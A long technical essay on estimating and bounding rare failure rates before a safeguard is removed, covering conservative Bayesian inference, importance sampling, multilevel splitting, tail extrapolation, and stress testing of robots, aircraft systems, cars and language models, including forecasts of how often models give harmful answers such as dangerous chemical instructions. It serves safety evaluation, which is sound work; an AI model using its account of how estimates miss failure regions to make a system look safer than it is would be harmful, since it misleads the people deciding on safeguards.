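People can rarely justify a probability for every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend one or two statements. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure from an unsafe state is below 0.001. Conservative Bayesian inference calculates the least favourable result across all the priors that agree with such a statement. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, and Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have extended it.

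Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic case. Before the test, an assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, an ambitious engineering goal. The assessor wants to know how likely it is that the rate is at most $b$, the less strict limit that the system must meet. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After $n$ failure-free trials, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

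$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 10,000. The number of failure-free trials that brings the confidence to 95% depends heavily on $\theta$:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more trials than the 2,995 in the zero-failure test, while one who can justify starting at 90% needs less than a third as many. The justification for that starting figure is the method's weak point, because the method makes the least favourable assumption about everything else. If the evidence supported only 50% but the assessor claimed 90%, the guaranteed confidence after 830 failure-free trials would be 68%, not 95%, and the test results would not reveal the mistake.

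It is also very sensitive to failures. A failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 could be exactly zero. If the assessor's entire 90% confidence were placed on a rate of zero, one failure would rule that rate out and leave no confidence that the system meets the limit. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that avoiding a similar loss of confidence requires a more detailed prior, including evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

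They also calculated how many trials without a failure would justify a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible, 4,602 are enough. They then kept only a few features of that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, which raised the number to between about 39,000 and 47,000. A mathematically convenient prior can make a test look about ten times as informative as the stated beliefs justify.

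### Conditions for a valid count

The basic calculations treat the trials as independent, so that a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in the next. Salako and Zhao point out that a self-driving car may make a series of mistakes when driving conditions suddenly change. Suppose a system fails in 1% of trials overall, but in bursts that average 100 failures, with long clean periods between them. In Salako and Zhao's model, it would pass a 299-trial test about 96% of the time, compared with 5% if its failures were independent. They found that when an assessor allows for such dependence, a long clean run can give less confidence than a run with some failures. One possible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against bursts, while a clean run may fall between two bursts.

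Restarting the system between trials and drawing each starting situation at random makes independence much more plausible, but it also hides faults that take time to develop. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that counts its runs and fails once the count passes 65,535. They argue that such examples make the usual statistics invalid for most software. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, had already answered Tudor that the main uncertainty comes from how software interacts with the world, which is random even if the program isn't. Both sides are partly right. The statistics work if each trial starts from the same internal state as a real use and lasts as long as the system will run between restarts, but a million one-hour trials are no evidence about a robot's tenth hour of continuous operation.

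The test must also represent the operating conditions. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

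Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs must have the same distribution in the test as in use. In practice the distributions never match exactly, but a team can sometimes allow for the difference. If no situation is more than $C$ times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $C$ times the rate under test conditions, so the team can multiply its bound by $C$. If $C$ is 5, 3,000 clean trials support a limit of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. As with the robots' collision bound, this doesn't work if the test leaves out a situation that occurs in use.

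Testers must notice every failure. If they notice only a share $d$ of failures, then $n$ trials with no observed failure give a bound of about

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

If reviewers spot 60% of a chatbot's harmful answers, they would need 5,000 clean answers to support the same limit on the rate of harmful answers that 3,000 would support with perfect detection. Checking can also take far longer than running the trials. Ashmore's program could process about a million cases a second on each core alone, but only 320 when another program had to check every result.

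The same formula shows how much evidence failure-free trials provide when the safeguard is on, with $d = 1-r$ for a safeguard with recall $r$. If the recall is 0.99, a million failure-free trials with the safeguard provide no more evidence about the policy than 10,000 failure-free trials without it. Even this assumes that the recall is correct and that the policy would meet the same situations after the safeguard is removed.

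### When retraining resets the count

The count applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Daniels and Tudor would restart the test after any software change unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier data, and they limit the result to the hardware used in the test. The case for restarting is especially strong for a trained policy. A programmer who corrects one line can often say which functions it affects, but retraining adjusts many of a neural network's weights at once, so a change meant to improve braking may also alter the steering. The count of failure-free trials therefore restarts at zero after retraining.

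The same is true when a company replaces the language model behind a service, or when engineers change a sensor or the software that prepares the policy's inputs. If a policy keeps learning during use, every update creates a new version, so the count of failure-free trials never builds up.

Some changes don't require resetting the count, such as new logging software that can't affect the policy's inputs, actions or timing. After retraining, an old trial can still count if the new policy would have acted identically throughout, because the trial would have ended the same way. If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, a team can check this by feeding it the recorded observations and seeing whether it picks the same action at every step. This works only if the team didn't use those trials in the retraining, since the policy may have learned to behave well on them. In simulation it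 is simpler to run the new policy through a fresh test.

Retraining often follows a failure, and restarting the count from zero may then be too generous. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix achieved nothing. In the example with 46 future demands and all failure rates equally plausible, this takes 9,229 trials in total, including the failed one. Restarting from zero after the fix would take at most 9,204 in total, if the failure came on the last trial of the first test, and far fewer if it came early. Neither rule covers a fix that makes the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that high confidence in the new version seems to require running it for a long time without a failure.

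Repeated fixing improves software slowly. In one command and control system, engineers corrected faults as they found them. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times, because the common faults were gone and each remaining one took longer to find. Even if every fix works, a team can't reach a very low failure rate this way without a very long test.

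Retraining after every failed test until a version passes has the same problem as testing several policies and keeping the best. If each version's failure rate is exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is 51%. The team should therefore record how many versions it has tested and require a longer test of the one that finally passes.

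## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A clean test puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but sometimes a team needs an estimate of the rate itself, for example to work out how many extra failures removal would cause. The obvious way to get one is plain sampling, which means running the system under its normal operating conditions and counting failures. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the estimate from $n$ runs has a relative standard error of

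$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, estimating the failure rate with an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in a million, that takes 100 million runs, or 190 years at one run a minute. Bounding the rate at that level would take 3 million runs without a failure.

Importance sampling, multilevel splitting and tail extrapolation can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to estimate a rare failure rate. They require a simulator, or a model that testers can run as often as they like with the safeguard off. These methods need fewer trials because they rely on assumptions about where the failures lie. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be far too low with no sign of the error in the data.

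### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous cases more often than they occur and reweights the results to estimate the true failure rate. Suppose a simulated car crashes only when the car ahead brakes hard, which happens on 1 trip in 1,000. Testers could force hard braking in half of the test runs and give each crash a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Five crashes in 10,000 runs would then give an estimate of 5 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in a million. At that rate, collecting 100 crashes would take about 200,000 runs, compared with 100 million if hard braking occurred at its normal frequency.

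In general, let $x$ describe everything random about a run, let $f(x)$ be its probability in use and $g(x)$ its probability in the test, and let $F$ be the set of runs that fail. Multiplying and dividing by $g(x)$ gives

$$\Pr(F) = \sum_{x \in F} f(x) = \sum_{x \in F} g(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}.$$

The last sum is an average over test runs in which each failure counts for $w(x) = f(x)/g(x)$. Testers therefore draw $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $g$ and calculate

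$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x_i \in F} w(x_i).$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, provided the test can produce every failure that could occur in use. It also depends on knowing $f$. If cars ahead actually brake hard on 2 trips in 1,000, the estimate above is half what it should be, and adding more runs will not correct it.

A standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, shows how large the saving can be. It exceeds 5 with probability 2.87 in 10 million. If a value above 5 counts as a failure, plain sampling needs about 350 million draws for a 10% error. Suppose the testers draw from a normal distribution with mean 5 instead. Half of the draws are now failures, and the weight is

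$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-5)^2/2}} = e^{12.5 - 5x}.$$

A draw of 5 has a weight of 3.7 in a million, and a draw of 6 has a weight of 2.5 in 100 million. Because the weights vary this much, 100 failures are no longer enough, but about 570 draws are.

Now suppose that values below −5 are failures too, and the testers don't know it. They still draw from the distribution centred on 5. These are the typical results of 10,000 draws:

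| | Failures above 5 only | Failures above 5 and below −5 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate per 10 million | 2.87 | 5.73 |
| Typical estimate per 10 million | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Relative standard error calculated from the draws | 2.4% | 2.4% |

With the second failure region, the estimate is half the true value, yet its standard error still looks small. A draw below −5 would turn up about once in $10^{23}$ draws and have a weight above $10^{16}$. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because of a draw that will practically never happen. The standard error is calculated from the weights the testers did see, so it doesn't account for the missing region. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the same problem applies to language models, where the observed weights can look healthy while a group of failures that never appeared makes the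 true error arbitrarily large.

If the testers knew about both regions, they could take half of their draws from a distribution centred on −5, and about 570 draws would again be enough. A common precaution is to take some of the draws, say a tenth, from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents absurdly large estimates. But a failure below −5 would appear only about once in 35 million draws, so testers who didn't know about the second region still wouldn't find it.

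High estimates of the failure rate are more trustworthy than low ones. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of repetitions, since otherwise its average would be above the true rate. No such limit applies to how often it can fall far below the true rate. This is a problem for removal decisions, because a low estimate is what would justify removing the safeguard.

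### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a rare event as a chain of more common steps towards it. For two robots that might collide, the steps could be the gap between them falling below 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 centimetres, and finally reaching zero. If $L_k$ means that a run has reached step $k$, then

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) = \Pr(L_1)\,\Pr(L_2 \mid L_1) \cdots \Pr(L_6 \mid L_5).$$

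The testers estimate each factor separately:

1. Start $N$ runs from ordinary starting states. Whenever the gap first falls below 50 centimetres, save the state of the simulation. The share of runs that get this far estimates $\Pr(L_1)$.
2. Pick $N$ of the saved states at random, with repeats, and continue each one with fresh random events until it either reaches 40 centimetres or ends. The share that reach 40 estimates $\Pr(L_2 \mid L_1)$.
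3. Repeat this for each remaining step, then multiply the six shares.

If each of the six steps has a probability of 0.1, the collision rate is 1 in a million. In the ideal case, each estimated share has a squared relative error of $(1-0.1)/(0.1N)$, or $9/N$, and the six errors add up to roughly $54/N$. For an overall error of 10%, $54/N = 0.01$, so $N$ is 5,400 and the six steps take about 32,000 runs in total. Plain sampling would need about 3,000 times as many runs, and many of the runs here are short because they start partway through.

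The ideal case assumes that the runs at each step are independent and start from a representative set of states. In practice, the second step's 5,400 runs start from only about 540 saved states, and by the last step most runs may descend from a handful of the original runs. The real error is then larger than the formula gives. If the policy and the simulator involve no randomness after the start, all runs from the same saved state are identical, so the testers have to vary the saved states. If no run reaches a step, the whole product is zero.

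The score that defines the steps can also be a poor measure of danger. Suppose that, besides the gradual approaches, one run in a million starts with a frozen sensor, and such runs always end in a collision. The true rate is now 2 in a million. But 5,400 ordinary starts have only about a 0.5% chance of including a frozen sensor, so the estimate will nearly always be about half the true rate. This is the same problem as the second region in the normal distribution example, but engineers could easily overlook it here.

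### Tail extrapolation

Tail extrapolation fits a curve to the worst scores and extends it to the point of failure. Suppose the robots' smallest gap is under 20 centimetres in 1 run in 100 and under 15 in 1 run in 1,000. If each further 5 centimetres makes the event ten times rarer, then for a gap of $d$ centimetres

$$\log_{10} \Pr(\text{gap} < d) = -6 + \frac{d}{5},$$

and a collision, at $d = 0$, has a probability of 1 in a million. Ten thousand runs contain about ten gaps under 15 centimetres, so the testers could fit this line without ever seeing a collision.

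This method uses the fewest resources of the three but relies on the strongest assumption. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. It doesn't establish whether ten near misses are far enough into the tail for the shape to have settled. A policy that brakes hard at 8 centimetres would collide less often than the line predicts, while one whose sensors can't detect objects closer than 10 centimetres would collide more often. The scores also have to come from runs without the safeguard, because a filter that stops the robots at a safety margin removes the smallest gaps from the data.

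### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) applied these ideas to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They define low-probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has some property, given a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare for random sampling. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The rare event they studied was a particular token getting the highest score.

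The experiments used models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by commercial standards. The inputs were random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as Spanish words or Python code. For each source, 4.3 billion random inputs provided reference values for how often the model output each token, and the test used 256 tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method then estimated those rates using 65,536 runs of the model.

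Two of the methods used importance sampling, shifting the inputs towards tokens that raise the target's score. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations, its internal numerical values, without looking for an input that triggers the target. The better extrapolation method split each recorded activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both forms of importance sampling did better than both extrapolation methods, and the simpler extrapolation method barely beat guessing a constant.

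Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation. Importance sampling would fail on a model that computed a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed to be impossible to reverse, because nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output. Treating the hash as random would give the output's probability immediately. Their comparison also helped methods that often returned zero, because they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a curve fitted to the true rates. Those rates are unknown in a real assessment.

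### Forecasting from the ten worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied tail extrapolation to commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They wanted to predict how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be from a test of 100 to 1,000. For each prompt, they measured the probability $p$ that the model gives a certain harmful answer, and converted it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores,

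$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b,$$

where $1/n$ is the share of prompts that score at least $\psi$. This means that $-\log p$ for the worst prompt in $n$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of $e^{-16}$, or 1 in 9 million, and the worst in 1,000 has $e^{-12}$, or 1 in 160,000. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75. If the line continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of $e^{-9}$, and the worst in 100,000 will have $e^{-6.75}$, about 1 in 850. If the first measurement had been $e^{-15}$, the last prediction would be 1 in 2,200. The predictions are this sensitive because the line is fitted to a few extreme prompts.

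The main experiments covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The main method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. Since 72% of the main method's forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000.

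Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues forecast across at most three orders of magnitude, and always for prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Removing a safeguard may change the mix of prompts, since people who learn that a classifier is gone may start asking different questions.

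### Splitting on internal activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried multilevel splitting on Wu and Hilton's small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Splitting is poorly suited to text because a small change to a sentence can change the output completely, so they worked with the activations just before the model computes its token scores. Their splitting score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when this difference reaches zero.

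Splitting starts with a population of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It sets a level from the population's current scores, discards every activation below that level, copies the rest and moves the copies randomly without letting them drop below the level. It repeats this until the score reaches zero, then multiplies together the shares kept in each round to estimate the rate. On rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. Splitting gave estimates centred closer to the truth. Wu and Hilton's recombination method also avoided zeros, but its estimates were generally too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

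Which method was best depended on how the scoring treated underestimates. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true rate $p$ with the penalty

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high receives 1.4, and an estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu designed another penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the assessor choose how much worse underestimates are. When errors in both directions counted about equally, splitting performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method performed best because it tends to overestimate.

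Someone deciding whether to remove a safeguard has good reason to penalize underestimates heavily. Recombination's upward bias doesn't make it the safe choice, because that bias came from a false assumption of independence, which could produce underestimates on another model. The activations that splitting reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu say their results haven't been tested at modern scale.

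### Results on larger models

Other 2026 studies used larger models, mostly with importance sampling. They fixed the prompt and estimated how often the model's random sampling of words led to a harmful answer, whereas Wu and Hilton varied the input and made the output deterministic.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token. When it was sampled 10,000 times per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The researchers also estimated how often each question gets a harmful answer by shifting the model's activations so that it refused less often, sampling from this unsafe version, and weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write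 it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Estimates that low are hard to check, because the 10,000 ordinary answers used for comparison contain only one harmful answer on average.

Rewording a question, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one question about demeaning people because of their gender, the model Phi-4 had an estimated rate of 5 in a trillion, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a rate of 1.5 in 1,000. Even if the other 24 had a rate of zero, the average over the rewordings would be 6 in 100,000. A very low rate for a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a deployed service. Angell and colleagues also relied on another model to judge which answers were harmful, and judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly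 flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate can't fall much below 1 in 10,000, however safe the model is.

The rarest events with well-checked probability estimates are in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which went down to 1 in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often while staying close to the original, then used the copy for importance sampling. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The larger of their two models, Gemma-2, has 2.6 billion parameters.

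They could check such low rates because most of their events were the appearance of a chosen token, whose probability they could calculate precisely from the model's token probabilities. This also made the problem easier, because they could train the copy directly to raise that token's probability. There is no equally obvious training signal for an agent deleting a customer's database. Preliminary tests suggested that the method tolerates an imperfect signal, though its errors grow as the signal gets worse.

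*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to partly written replies. The method repeatedly groups the replies by a score, copies those in sparsely filled groups, drops some from crowded ones and adjusts the weights to match. It was tested on a small story-writing model that produces a toxic story about once in 80,000, and whether it beat plain sampling depended on the score. Grouping by the model's activations early and by toxicity later was up to 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by toxicity throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient, presumably because a story that becomes toxic may start harmlessly.

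The method was also tested on Llama-3.1-8B, but at harmful-answer rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. Over five runs of 1,024 replies, its best version was off by 14%, 16% and 26% for three kinds of harm. Plain sampling with the same number of replies would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. The method runs on a model of this size, but these results don't show that it needs fewer replies than plain sampling at these rates.

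Importance sampling and splitting produced their checked estimates of probabilities below 1 in 100,000 on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Only the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues used commercial models, and its large errors make it better suited to detecting danger than to ruling it out.

### Accelerated driving simulation

Driving researchers have used importance sampling for longer, and their version is closer to a removal decision because it tests the whole vehicle. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual procedure. Testers start with a statistical model of natural traffic, make the surrounding vehicles more aggressive, run the car in that traffic, and weight each crash by the ratio of its natural probability to its probability in the test.

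*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) adjusts the test distribution as crashes occur. In a highway scenario, this was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. If the same factor held at a crash rate of 1 in a million, estimating that rate with a 10% relative error would still take 5 to 50 million runs. Compared with real driving, the method was 10 to 300 times faster per processor. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applies adaptive importance sampling to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system, and treats it as a black box. An outside assessor could therefore do the same without the developer's source code. Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the model's weights.

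Feng and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the surrounding vehicles to act dangerously at critical moments, using only data from those moments. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. However, traffic that exposes one car's weaknesses may miss another's. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on this work by adapting the test environment, and compares the crash-rate estimates and the number of tests needed for three vehicles.

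All these results depend on the model of natural traffic. If sudden cut-ins are ten times rarer in the model than in real traffic, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low, and faster testing will not correct the error.

### Checks that an assessor should demand

An assessor should ask the developers to show that the whole procedure gives the right answer in a case where the answer is already known. For example, they could use it to estimate how often the robots come within 20 centimetres of each other, which is common enough to measure by plain sampling. A better test is for someone else to plant a second kind of failure at a known rate without telling the people who run the estimate. This would have revealed the missing region at −5 in the normal-distribution example.

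The reference rate used to check an estimate has to be precise. Parulekar and Liu point out that their reference rate for a 1-in-a-billion event is based on about four occurrences, which gives it a relative standard error of 48%. Liu and colleagues report an average estimate within 1.0% of their reference for toxic stories, but that reference has an error of about 28% because about a million ordinary stories contained only about 13 toxic ones.

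The developers should also repeat the estimate from several starting points. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. Their method repeatedly rewrites the end of a story and keeps or rejects each change, gradually moving towards rarer text. They ran several chains of these rewrites and discarded results where the chains disagreed too much. When they doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the rarest text changed by nearly their own size, so they trusted only the order of magnitude of those estimates. But repetition helps only if the starting points really differ. A hundred estimates that all draw from the distribution centred on 5 would agree closely, even though each was half the true value.

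Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence, especially if they use different scores or ways of making failures common. For every failure known from logs or deliberate searches, the assessor can also check how likely the test distribution was to produce it and what weight it would have had. A known failure with an enormous weight reveals a region that the estimate has missed. When two methods disagree and nobody can explain why, the assessor should use the higher estimate.

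Developers should report how many of their repeated estimates were zero and keep the zeros in the average. In Liu and colleagues' toxic-story experiment, splitting with random groups returned zero in 91% of runs. The average was 1.7 times the reference rate with the zeros included, and would have been about 20 times that rate without them. Reporting a single typical run would have been worse, because the estimate would have been zero.

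A zero estimate also supports a much weaker bound than it seems to, because the bound depends on where failures are assumed to be possible. Suppose the simulated car completes 10,000 test runs without a crash, with the car ahead braking hard in half of them. If crashes can happen only after hard braking, each crash would have a weight of 0.002, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.002 × 3/10,000, or 6 in 10 million. If crashes can also happen on ordinary trips, which have a weight of about 2 in this test, the bound is about 6 in 10,000, a thousand times higher.

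## Searching for failures and proving their absence

An estimate of the failure rate can miss a kind of failure that nobody knew about. Falsification, a deliberate search for a case in which the system fails, is the usual way to find such failures. Testers run the policy in a simulator with its safeguard off and change the conditions until the policy fails. They can ignore how often those conditions occur in use, so the search is fast but doesn't produce a failure rate. A proof instead shows that no failure is possible within a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings.

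### Scoring how close a run came to failure

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe falsification as an optimisation problem. The tester controls a sequence of disturbances $x$, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. Each run gets a score $c(x)$ for how far it stayed from failure, with negative scores for runs that failed, and the search looks for

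$$x^* = \arg\min_x c(x).$$

Without such a score, a run that ended safely would give no hint of where to look next.

As an example, two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the two distances in feet, a natural score is

$$c = \min_t \max\left(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\right).$$

Suppose a search scores each run by how many feet the aircraft clear the separation limit, which is 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft that pass 600 feet apart at the same altitude score 100, and an aircraft that passes 180 feet directly above another scores 80, so the second run ranks as more dangerous. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.2 for the first run and 0.8 for the second, which reverses the order. A poor choice of units can therefore steer the search away from the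 easiest failures.

Corso and colleagues sort the search algorithms by what they need from the simulator. Ordinary optimisation needs only the final score of each run, but the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Path planning restarts the simulator from promising intermediate states, which saves work but works poorly with randomness that the tester can't control. Reinforcement learning trains an adversary that reacts to the situation at each step. It handles randomness and long runs better but may need many runs to learn.

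### Adaptive stress testing step by step

Some failure is nearly always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude. In their simulator, the search controls how the pilots fly, except for the vertical manoeuvres that follow an instruction. The total reward for a run is

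$$G = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is how likely the pilots' manoeuvres are in that situation, according to a statistical model built from radar data. The distance $d$ is how close the aircraft came, and $R$ is a fixed bonus. If the bonus is large enough, the search first looks for any failure and then for likelier ones. It builds a tree of the choices it has tried:

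1. Start each run from the same position. At every time step, pick a seed for the simulator's random number generator, which fixes the pilots' next manoeuvres.
2. At a point the search has visited before, either try a new seed or reuse the old one with the highest value of $Q + k\sqrt{\ln N / n}$. $Q$ is the average reward that followed that seed, $N$ counts the visits to this point, $n$ counts how often the search has used the seed there, and $k$ is a constant. The second term favours seeds that have had few tries.
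3. At a point the search hasn't visited before, add it to the tree and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Calculate the reward, update the averages along the path, save the run if it is the best so far, and start again.

Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 such rounds for each of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found near-collisions from 18 of those positions. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to a first instruction, so the climbing aircraft began its climb from below the other. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

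*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found likelier failures more efficiently.

Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by running two simulators side by side and rewarding failures that occurred in only one of them. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found failures unique to ACAS X from 10 of them and failures unique to TCAS from 22. This design suits a removal decision well because one simulator could run the policy with its safeguard and the other without it, so the search would look directly for failures that removal would add. Swapping the two simulators would reveal failures that the safeguard causes.

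### Learning where an agent fails

Adaptive stress testing works best with a score for near misses. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had only a yes-or-no failure signal and agents that rarely failed. In one task, the agent had to drive a simulated car around a randomly generated track without hitting a wall, and in the other, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing from a random starting pose. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes and had trained for fewer than 300,000, so there were hardly any failures to learn from.

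The researchers found more failures in the training record, because an agent fails much more often early in training. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. They then searched for failures in the finished agent by drawing many starting conditions from the normal distribution, running the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until the agent failed. The figures are medians over five agents per task.

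| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |

For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. The predictor also helped the researchers choose between agents. When they tested 50 versions of the humanoid agent with random tests, 36 never failed, so they couldn't rank those 36. By using the predictor to focus the tests and reweighting the results, they picked an agent more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

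The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The assumption held well enough in these two tasks, but a safeguard could easily make it false. If the safeguard was on throughout training, the record contains few of the failures the policy would have without it, so the predictor has few relevant examples to learn from.

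Later methods do more than choose the starting condition. The 2023 driving tests by Feng and colleagues, for example, also controlled the surrounding vehicles during the run. Learning from weaker versions of the same agent is still useful where failures are very rare and there is no good score for near misses.

### What an empty search shows

A single failure refutes the claim that a policy never fails, but it doesn't show how often the policy fails. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions from 18% of their starting positions because they chose positions likely to lead to one and then let the search pick the worst manoeuvres. In nearly 6 million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision about once in 5,700. The length of a search is also a poor guide to the failure rate. With the predictor, Uesato and colleagues needed about seven times as many episodes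 to find a failure in the humanoid as in the car, although the humanoid failed 110 times less often.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues' search found no near-collision from 82 of their 100 two-aircraft starting positions, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

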